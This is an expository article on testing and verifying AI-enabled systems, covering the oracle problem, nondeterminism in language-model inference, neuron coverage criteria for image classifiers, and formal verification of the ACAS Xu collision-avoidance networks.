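# Quality assurance for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems, language models and multimodal agents

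## What conventional testing assumes and what learned components change

Quality assurance means finding out whether a product is good enough to use and keeping it that way as people change it. For software, this includes writing down what a program must do, checking the program against that specification, and keeping the evidence. Engineers developed most of these methods for programs that people write line by line. Many products now contain learned components, such as neural networks that detect pedestrians, language models that answer customers, and robot arms that follow written instructions. Their makers must still decide whether to release them, but many of the older methods rest on assumptions that these components do not satisfy.

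Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Evaluation, a term more common among AI researchers, means measuring how well a system does over a collection of examples or tasks. It produces a score, say 87% correct, and somebody still has to decide whether that is enough. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs.

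### A conventional test at work

Suppose a car park has this rule: a stay of up to 30 minutes is free, and a longer stay costs 2 euros for every hour begun since arrival, up to a maximum of 20 euros. The rule is a specification, a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to judge its behaviour against. A programmer might turn it into this function:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
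    if minutes <= 30:
        return 0
    hours = math.ceil(minutes / 60)   # round up
    return min(2 * hours, 20)
```

A test case is an input together with its expected result. Given an input of 90 minutes, the function should return 4. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the result is correct, which here is the rule plus a little arithmetic.

The 90-minute test runs three of the four statements in the function and skips `return 0`. Coverage measures how much of a system, or of its possible situations, a set of tests has exercised. Adding a 20-minute test brings statement coverage to 100%. Even then, if the programmer had typed `<` instead of `<=`, both tests would pass, and a driver who left after exactly 30 minutes would pay 2 euros. A tester who reads the rule will therefore try 30 minutes too. The fix is one character on one line. The team keeps the 30-minute test as a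 regression test and repeats it after every change to check that what used to work still works.

Formal verification would prove, without any test runs, that nobody can ever pay more than 20 euros, because the function returns either 0 or the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 20.

### Networks, language models, agents and machines

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label. A training algorithm sets the weights by comparing the output with the desired output on one example after another and adjusting every weight slightly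 to reduce the error. Programmers write this algorithm, but they don't write the rule that the finished network uses to tell cats from dogs.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Large language models (LLMs) get their abilities from training on enormous quantities of text. Multimodal models also take in images or sound.

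An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take several steps towards a goal. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates how this works with a customer-service agent that handles refunds. Software assembles a context from the customer's message, the refund policy and a list of available tools. The model generates text, and the software extracts an action from it, such as looking up the order. The tool then returns a result, which goes into the context for the next round.

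A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant with software that senses and controls its physical behaviour. The controller is the part that turns measurements into commands; a thermostat is a simple example. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), the report of a research seminar in Japan, gives Waymo's cars, Google's Wing delivery drones and the Da Vinci surgical platform as examples of systems that increasingly use machine learning. The learned part may interpret the camera images, choose the commands, or do both.

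### Examples in place of rules

In the parking function the code is the behaviour, so coverage of the code means something. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a repeated multiplication and addition, and nearly all of it executes for nearly every input. One photograph of a cat can give almost complete code coverage and reveal nothing about dogs. (Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of lines, under the name neuron coverage.)

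Conventional tests remain useful because a product built on a language model still consists largely of ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a product into an outer shell of interfaces, tool calls and retries, a middle layer that assembles the prompts, and the model itself. Conventional tests still work on the shell. The middle layer needs those tests plus some judgement of meaning, and the model needs statistical evaluation because abilities such as multi-step reasoning come from training and cannot be inspected in the code. Faults can also spread between layers. A formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt, which can lead to a strange answer, so a tester who sees only the answer may blame the model.

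Learned components also lack most of a specification. Nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers train a network on examples instead. The examples serve as the specification, but they don't cover the cases that lie between them. Some requirements are still easy to state, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. But at the seminar that Zheng and colleagues organised, Ruzica Piskac of Yale argued that legal, policy and ethical considerations often make it hard to formalise properties in advance. Lei Ma, another speaker there, said that formal methods for ordinary software typically end in a proof or a counterexample, while large learned models call for statistical bounds, and that it is an open question which of their properties anyone can prove.

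### When nobody knows the right answer

The parking tester could work out that 90 minutes costs 4 euros, but often nobody knows the right result, or finding it thousands of times takes too much work. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) named it as the main challenge in its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, but the problem predates those guidelines. People build ocean simulations because they do not know what the ocean will do, and *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) treats these simulations as software whose correct output is unknown.

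For learned systems, the expected output usually comes from a person who looks at the picture and labels what it contains. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that companies tend to buy these labels from outside firms, sometimes at a high price. Even a label may not be enough to judge text, because a question can have many good answers in different words. Ma and colleagues point out that the standard check, "expected == actual", doesn't work in this case. A second language model can judge the answers instead, but it may be biased or inconsistent. Another option is a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, but someone has to choose its threshold.

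Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, lets a tester find faults without knowing the correct output. The tester checks a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how outputs should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. To test a program that computes sines to that precision, the tester can run it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding explains, the program is wrong.

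Satisfying a relation is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than violating it is that the program is faulty. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, and catching the fault takes another relation, such as sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Finding good relations is slow and expensive, which is why the ocean-model paper proposes to automate part of the work. Learned systems add a further difficulty because their relations usually rest on judgement rather than a theorem. A slightly darker photograph of a stop sign should still get the label "stop sign", but at some degree of darkness a person could not read the sign either, so someone has to decide how much darkening the relation should allow.

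### The same input, a different output

Call `parking_fee(90)` a million times and it returns 4 a million times. Ordinary programs can vary too, when parallel processes race each other or an outside service is slow, but engineers treat this as an exception to control. In language models variation is part of the normal design. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example in which the refund agent's model gives scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 to four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, deny the request. The software converts a score z into a probability with the formula

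p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidates and T is a setting known as the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software then draws at random, so in more than a third of runs the agent does something other than look up the order. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first option to 86.9%; raising T to 2 cuts it to 45.3% and gives outright denial 7.9%.

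The random draw is easy to control because it comes from a pseudo-random generator. A tester who fixes the generator's starting value, or seed, gets the same draws again. At temperature zero, the software takes the top-scoring token and draws nothing. Even then, repeated runs often produce different output.

The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that token may change.

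Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the results of four models varied at temperature zero across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). In one pair of runs, the most likely next word was "know", at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was "have", at 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". For a small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, still enough to reverse a close comparison between two models.

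Yuan and colleagues attribute day-to-day changes in the order of addition to how the processor schedules parallel work. The AI company Thinking Machines disagreed in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, saying the main cause is variation in server load, which changes the batch size. The software library chooses its order of summation based on batch size, so one user's request can change a word in the reply to another request that arrives at the same moment. An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports this account. They ran the same texts through a small model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solitary runs always matched exactly, but batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps. At each of those 62 steps, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other.

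That is 0.19% of steps, but the share of whole answers affected can be much larger. On school mathematics problems, in a coarser number format and without any remedy, 53.8% of the generated answers differed in at least one place when the problem was run in a batch rather than alone. A tester could also miss the effect by testing only one text length. In one of the models, more than half the steps showed some numerical disturbance with texts of 256 tokens, and none did with texts of 512.

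Agents add sources of variation outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal's classification, in condensed form, runs as follows:

| Where variation enters | What changes | What a tester can hold fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | The token drawn | Seed, temperature, model, context |
| Model serving | The scores, in their last digits | Number format, batch size and software on one's own servers; usually little on a rented service |
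| Context | Retrieved documents, memory, list of tools | A saved copy of the context |
| Tools and surroundings | Databases, web pages, the clock | Recorded responses or a simulated environment |

A single successful run is therefore weak evidence about an agent, and testers repeat each task and count.

### Repairs that spread, and a world that moves

The fault in the parking function was on one line, and correcting it could not affect the 20-euro maximum. In a network, no single line contains the fault, so developers repair it by training the network further, which changes weights that all its other behaviour also depends on.

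Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to separate their two leading candidate tokens more widely, so that rounding would swap them less often. The share of answers that changed under batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, with larger drops when they trained for wider separation. An earlier version of the method, which raised the score of the correct token instead of the model's top choice, created new near-ties. The models were small and the training runs short, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to larger models.

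Regression tests matter more under these conditions, but they are harder to write. They usually compare the new version's output with the old version's, but output that is worded differently may still be good. Ma and colleagues suggest testing for stable behaviour instead. For a model that writes code, a tester could phrase one request in 100 equivalent ways and require working code for at least 95 of them. Because this test only requires a minimum success rate, a new version can pass while failing on a phrasing that used to work.

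Even a reliable failure rate applies only to inputs like those used to measure it. Suppose a tester draws 300 photographs at random from those a system will process in use, and the system handles all 300 correctly. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99 to the power 300, about 5%, so the tester has fair grounds to believe that the rate is lower. This reasoning fails if the photographs were taken in Californian summers and the car will drive in Swedish winters. AI researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in use, and Zheng and colleagues list it among the main difficulties in verifying learned cyber-physical systems. The parking function is much less exposed to this problem because its rule covers a stay of 437 minutes whether or not anybody tested one.

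Controllers have an extra problem because their commands determine what they measure next. A small steering error can take a car to a position that the training drives never contained, where the next error may be larger. Engineers limit this risk by specifying the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. Someone must then ensure that the system operates only in those conditions.

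### What the standards bodies have done

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series is the international reference for testing ordinary software. It covers testing concepts, processes, documentation and test design techniques. IEEE (2022), which co-publishes the series, lists the current edition of part 1 as active. The 2020 guidelines on AI-based systems are part 11 of the series. ISO has since closed a review of them and still lists them as published.

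Newer work on testing AI is in a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) published part 2, an overview, in November 2025. Testers following it start from the risks of the particular system and choose their methods accordingly. It keeps the 29119 techniques and adds detail for AI. According to the final draft from ISO (2025), the test documentation for any AI system can meet the existing requirements. The same draft adds specialist tests for data quality and AI models, and specialist coverage measures.

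The remaining parts are less advanced. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), a January notice from a certification company, lists part 3, which covers verification and validation by formal methods, simulation and other means, as a draft. It lists part 7, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and part 8, on text systems that use generative AI, as under development. In April, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presented part 8 as a new international standard that Singapore had put forward. ISO lists part 8 as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. A company that tests a chatbot therefore has a published overview to follow, but only a draft for its own kind of system.

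## Image classifiers and the search for a measure of test coverage

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture against a fixed list of labels, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Its developers usually test it on labelled pictures kept out of training. An accuracy of 98% on these pictures does not show whether they exercised everything the network had learned or the same few things ten thousand times. Coverage helps answer that question for ordinary programs, and from 2017 researchers looked for an equivalent for networks.

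Line coverage was no use for measuring how thoroughly a neural network had been tested. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran fifteen networks on ten randomly chosen inputs each, and every network reached 100% line coverage, most of them with a single input.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit in a layer that combines its weighted inputs and outputs one number. It counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. The neuron coverage of a set of tests T is

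NC(T) = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons).

(The formula printed in the paper has "for all" inputs, but the accompanying text uses "at least one".) Take a layer of four neurons and two pictures, with the outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 within the layer:

| Neuron | Picture A | Picture B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1.0 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | 0.1 |
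| d | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At t = 0.5, picture A activates a and d, and picture B activates b and d. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75%, and the tester should look for a picture that activates c. But at t = 0 the same two pictures reach 100% coverage, and at t = 0.75 they reach only 50%.

The argument for neuron coverage is that different neurons tend to respond to different features, so an inactive neuron suggests a learned rule that no test has exercised. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in a digit classifier with 268 neurons. On average, two pictures of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while pictures of different digits shared about 46. Unlike line coverage, neuron coverage therefore reflects something about a picture's content.

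DeepXplore was also a test generator. It took several networks trained for the same task and used each as a test oracle for the others: if one network disagrees with the rest about a picture, at least one of them is wrong. Starting from a picture x that all of them put in class c, it picked one network j and one inactive neuron n, and changed the picture in small steps to increase

Σ F(k, x, c) − λ₁ · F(j, x, c) + λ₂ · f(n, x),

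where the sum runs over the other networks, F is a network's confidence in class c, and f is the output of the inactive neuron. The first two parts push network j away from the others' answer, and the last part raises neuron coverage. Constraints kept the pictures plausible, for example by allowing only changes in brightness. In one case a driving network steered left on a photograph of a road and right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

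DeepXplore found thousands of such disagreements, but the coverage term contributed little to finding them. In three runs on handwritten digits, switching it on raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and lowered the number of disagreements each time, in the first run from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argued that variety matters more than the count, because many disagreements can share one cause, and that the new pictures were more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixel values had changed from the original picture, and a larger change may just mean a more distorted picture.

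Full neuron coverage was also easy to reach. DeepXplore reached it in about 45 seconds for each of three networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, starting from 35 photographs. This excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. The networks distinguish 1,000 categories, so the starting photographs could have covered only a small fraction of them.

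### Dividing each neuron's range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with finer criteria. They first recorded every neuron's lowest and highest output over the training data.

For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into k equal sections and counts the share of sections, over all neurons, that the tests reach. Suppose a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training, k is 5, and four test pictures produce 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three outputs reach the sections 0–2 and 2–4, so this neuron's coverage is 2/5. The 12 falls outside the range and counts towards boundary coverage. Each neuron has two boundary regions, one below its minimum and one above its maximum, and boundary coverage is the share of these regions, over all neurons, that the tests reach. These tests reached one of this neuron's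 two regions.

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In the four-neuron table, neuron a is the most active for picture A and neuron b for picture B, so top-1 coverage is 50%. With k = 2, neuron d also counts, and coverage is 75%.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the criteria were related to defects by using adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes computed to make a network give a wrong answer. For a digit classifier with 148 neurons, the 10,000 standard test pictures covered 39.7% of the sections at k = 10,000 and 9.1% of the boundary regions. Adding 10,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 52.3% and 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

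This experiment is weak evidence. Coverage never falls when a tester adds pictures, and none of the enlarged test sets contained 10,000 extra ordinary pictures for comparison. One picture reaches at most one section per neuron, so at k = 10,000 the score depends heavily on the number of pictures. The problem is most extreme in a related DeepGauge measure, which counts distinct combinations of top neurons. On one large network, this measure was little more than a count of the photographs, since 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations and adding 5,000 adversarial versions brought the total to as many as 9,998.

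### Keeping or discarding a mutated picture

Coverage can also steer the search for new tests. Fuzzing means running a program on great numbers of altered inputs in the hope that some of them make it fail. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool keeps a queue of inputs and repeats these steps:

1. Take an input from the queue and mutate it. For a picture, this might mean changing the brightness, rotating it or adding noise.
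2. Run the system on the result and record a failure if the answer is wrong. For a picture, the usual check is a metamorphic relation: a slightly rotated 7 should still get the label 7.
3. If the mutated input covers something new, add it to the queue for further mutation. Otherwise discard it.

In the four-neuron example at t = 0.5, the tool would keep a mutated picture that activates c and discard one that activates only a and d. *TensorFuzz* (2018) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. *RobOT* (2021) describes a later tool, DeepHunter, which picks starting pictures at random and uses the DeepGauge criteria to guide the mutations.

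The method works well on ordinary programs when reaching new code brings the search closer to the fault. Suppose a program crashes only on one particular four-byte value and compares the bytes one at a time. A random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries. A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time detects that a new line has run when the first byte is right, keeps that input, and moves on to the second byte, so it needs only a few thousand tries. For a neural network, somebody has to show that activating a new neuron also brings the search closer to a fault.

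### The evidence against neuron coverage

Doubts about structural coverage criteria appeared in print in 2019. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. It argued that the earlier tools had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had little to do with it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result stated in its title.

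The largest test of the idea came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that penalises uneven activity within a layer, so that more neurons become active. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks, which classified digits or small photographs or steered a car. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite:

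| Quality | How they measured it | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding defects | Share of pictures that the network got wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for the realism of generated images | 1 | 44 |
| Impartiality | How evenly the network's answers were spread over the labels | 3 | 21 |

Both strong positive correlations between neuron coverage and defects came from one digit classifier under one attack. They were 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for the same network and attack was −0.67. A tester using neuron coverage as a guide would have had to know the right threshold in advance.

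The experiment is limited because the term added to raise coverage competes with the search for wrong answers. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Some of the negative correlations may therefore reflect this competition, and another way of raising coverage might do less harm. The "defects" were also all adversarial examples, a narrow class of fault. Still, the experiment directly tested the effect of raising neuron coverage, which any tool that maximises it must do.

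### What the defenders could answer

Harel-Canada and colleagues conceded that neuron coverage was not useless. They reported only a lack of correlation with finding defects, and warned against using neuron coverage as the goal of test generation. They added that researchers had raised similar doubts about code coverage, which may not correlate with finding defects either. Code coverage still helps engineers find parts of a program that no test has run. They can read an unexecuted line and write a test for it, but they usually can't interpret an inactive neuron in the same way.

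Retraining experiments provided better evidence for the defence. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tests with adversarial examples from gradient-based methods, which calculate the change to each pixel that most increases the network's error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated and extended it. Tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining than other tests. But coverage-driven fuzzing found failures that remained after retraining on gradient-based examples, so it reached faults that the gradient-based methods missed. That is a good reason to run a fuzzer, though its success may be due more to its mutations than to its coverage measure.

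Others blamed the particular measures. In 2023 a group proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, because thresholds discard information and neurons in a layer work together. NLC uses the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs, which describe how widely the outputs spread and how they vary together. It averages the absolute values of these numbers within each layer, then adds the averages across layers. In its designers' experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

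Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage measure. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a single neuron, giving a variance, and so a score, of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, even though the test suite is larger. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. It rises from 25 to 62.5 if the two smaller outputs come first, but stays at 100 if they come last.

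The effect showed up on real networks when Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times. The score varied by up to 4.22% on a set of small photographs and up to 10.42% on ImageNet. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop, but Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help guide a test generator.

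They object more broadly to judging a coverage measure by whether adversarial examples raise it, because a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less of a program than a broad suite that exposes none. They recommend checking whether a measure responds to test suites that detect more real or deliberately planted faults. In a small trial, they made 101 faulty versions of a classifier. The ordinary test pictures detected 44 of them and slightly perturbed pictures detected 46, although NLC's designers had treated the perturbed pictures as the weaker set. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed pictures are better, but it casts doubt on the assumed ranking.

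Researchers continue to publish coverage studies of image classifiers. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) starts from the old analogy with code, where covering more statements makes a tester more likely to find a problem. In a 2024 talk, Xiaofei Xie of Singapore Management University said that coverage criteria and fuzzing had turned up thousands of wrong predictions, but that it was unclear how meaningful these were or how they could help developers improve a model. Arcaini, Jin and Ma (2024) summarise the talk in *Trustworthy Machine Learning System Engineering Techniques for Practical Applications*.

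### Language models

Language models make the problem harder because the network runs once for every token. An answer of 500 tokens produces 500 sets of neuron outputs, and their order matters. One approach is to group similar internal states and study the movement between groups. Lei Ma presented one such framework, LUNA, at the March 2026 seminar in Japan that Zheng and colleagues organised. LUNA extracts a language model's internal states, compresses them into fewer dimensions, divides that space into regions, and builds a probabilistic model of the transitions between regions. It then attaches a meaning to the regions, such as how truthful the answers there tend to be.

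A tester could in principle count the regions and steps that a set of prompts reaches. With 20 regions there would be up to 400 possible steps, including those that stay in the same region. But LUNA's stated uses are detecting abnormal behaviour, analysing robustness and assessing truthfulness, and a count of regions would need the evidence about real faults that neuron coverage lacked. A more basic problem, which the participants also listed as unsolved for language, is deciding which differently worded inputs are equivalent. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether a new prompt covers anything new.

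### Covering a model of the world

The participants agreed that existing neural coverage metrics are too weak and poorly grounded to support safety arguments. They also considered full formal verification of realistic machine-learning systems infeasible. They proposed measuring test coverage of a symbolic world model instead of counting neurons. This model is an explicit description of the surroundings that the software builds from the output of its neural networks and then reasons about with rules.

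Suppose a car's world model records the kind of the nearest object (pedestrian, cyclist or car), its position (ahead, left or right) and the light (day or night). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. If the tests have produced 12 of them, coverage is 67%, and each missing situation can be described in words, such as a cyclist on the left at night. An engineer can stage that situation, and a safety assessor can ask why the tests left it out. The same approach extends to driving scenarios and to the trajectories of a robot arm.

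An explicit model also helps locate faults. If the car fails to brake and the model contains the cyclist, the fault lies in the rules or the controls. If the cyclist is missing from the model, the fault lies in perception. Xi Zheng described a system built this way for choosing drone landing sites, in which a language model proposes safety rules, people check them, and a logic engine applies them to each candidate site.

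Symbolic world-model coverage is still a proposal, and the seminar listed it among its near-term research tasks. Someone has to choose the categories, and a test suite with 100% coverage can still miss a fault that depends on something outside them, such as low sun or a wet lens. Perception errors can also distort the count. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian during a test, the software will record the wrong situation as covered unless the tester has an independent record of what was on the road.

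## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and the limits of proof

Coverage measures do not show how a network behaves on untested inputs. Formal verification can settle that if the network is small enough and someone can write the requirement as a formula. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another.

### A table too large for the aircraft

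After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry TCAS, a warning system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS follows hand-written if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that changing one rule can shift the collision risk and the number of needless alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For TCAS's successor, ACAS X, developers assigned probabilities to what the two aircraft might do next. A computer then worked out the best advice for every situation, balancing safety against needless alerts.

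The result is a table with a score for each piece of advice in each situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal part of ACAS Xu still takes more than 2 GB after thinning by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table. Each has about 13,000 parameters, so together they fit in under 3 MB.

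Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score determines the advisory given. A separate network is used for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

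Researchers check these networks against ten standard properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". As a formula, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980, v(int) ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

y(clear) > min(y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)).

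Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction and ψ the relative heading in radians, and v the speeds in feet per second. A heading difference near π, about 3.14, means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The property is weak because any turn satisfies the formula, including a turn the wrong way, even though at these speeds the aircraft cover the distance between them in under a second.

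### Proving a bound by hand

A verification task consists of a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every input in that set. In the ACAS Xu property, the input ranges are the precondition and the comparison of scores is the postcondition.

The method is easier to follow on a network with two inputs and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

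ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≤ 1.5.

1. Find the range of each neuron's input. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1.
2. Apply ReLU. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. Add the ranges. This gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, which is not enough to prove y ≤ 1.5.
4. Split on the sign of the first neuron's input. If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

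The two cases cover every allowed input, so y never exceeds 1 and the postcondition holds. The plain intervals gave too high a bound because they bounded each neuron separately. This allowed both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x1 − x2 to equal both 1 and −1.

With a bound of 2, this calculation couldn't prove the property, but the property could still be true. Disproving a property requires a counterexample. If the postcondition had been y ≤ 0.5, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would have disproved it, because it gives y = 1.

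Splitting on every neuron soon becomes impossible. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and splitting each one into two cases gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Many of these combinations are contradictory, and many neurons keep the same sign over the whole precondition, but a tool still has to avoid most of the remaining splits.

### What Reluplex added

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017. It searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition, and if it establishes that none exists, the property is proved. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network is linear except for the bend at zero in each neuron, so Reluplex starts by letting a neuron's output differ from the ReLU of its input. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits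 a neuron into its two linear cases only when the repairs keep failing.

Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first solver of its type designed specifically for deep neural networks. But it was slow. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Most of the leading tools today use better bounds to avoid splits. Over the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both neurons of the small network gives

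y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. This works because the bounds remain formulas in x1 and x2, which preserves how the neurons depend on each other. In a deeper network, a tool carries such linear bounds from layer to layer. The straight lines leave slack, and when too much accumulates, the tool splits a neuron or divides the input region, then computes new bounds for each piece. This procedure is called branch and bound. Graphics processors can handle many pieces at once.

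Many tools also search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, since a single input that violates the property disproves it. This automated search is called falsification.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

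The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that searches once for counterexamples and tries linear bounds once, without splitting, solved 46%. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of these counterexamples do not indicate a badly trained network, because the benchmark applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, which the original experiments did not.

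The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 92% and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how uneven the progress is:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
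| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
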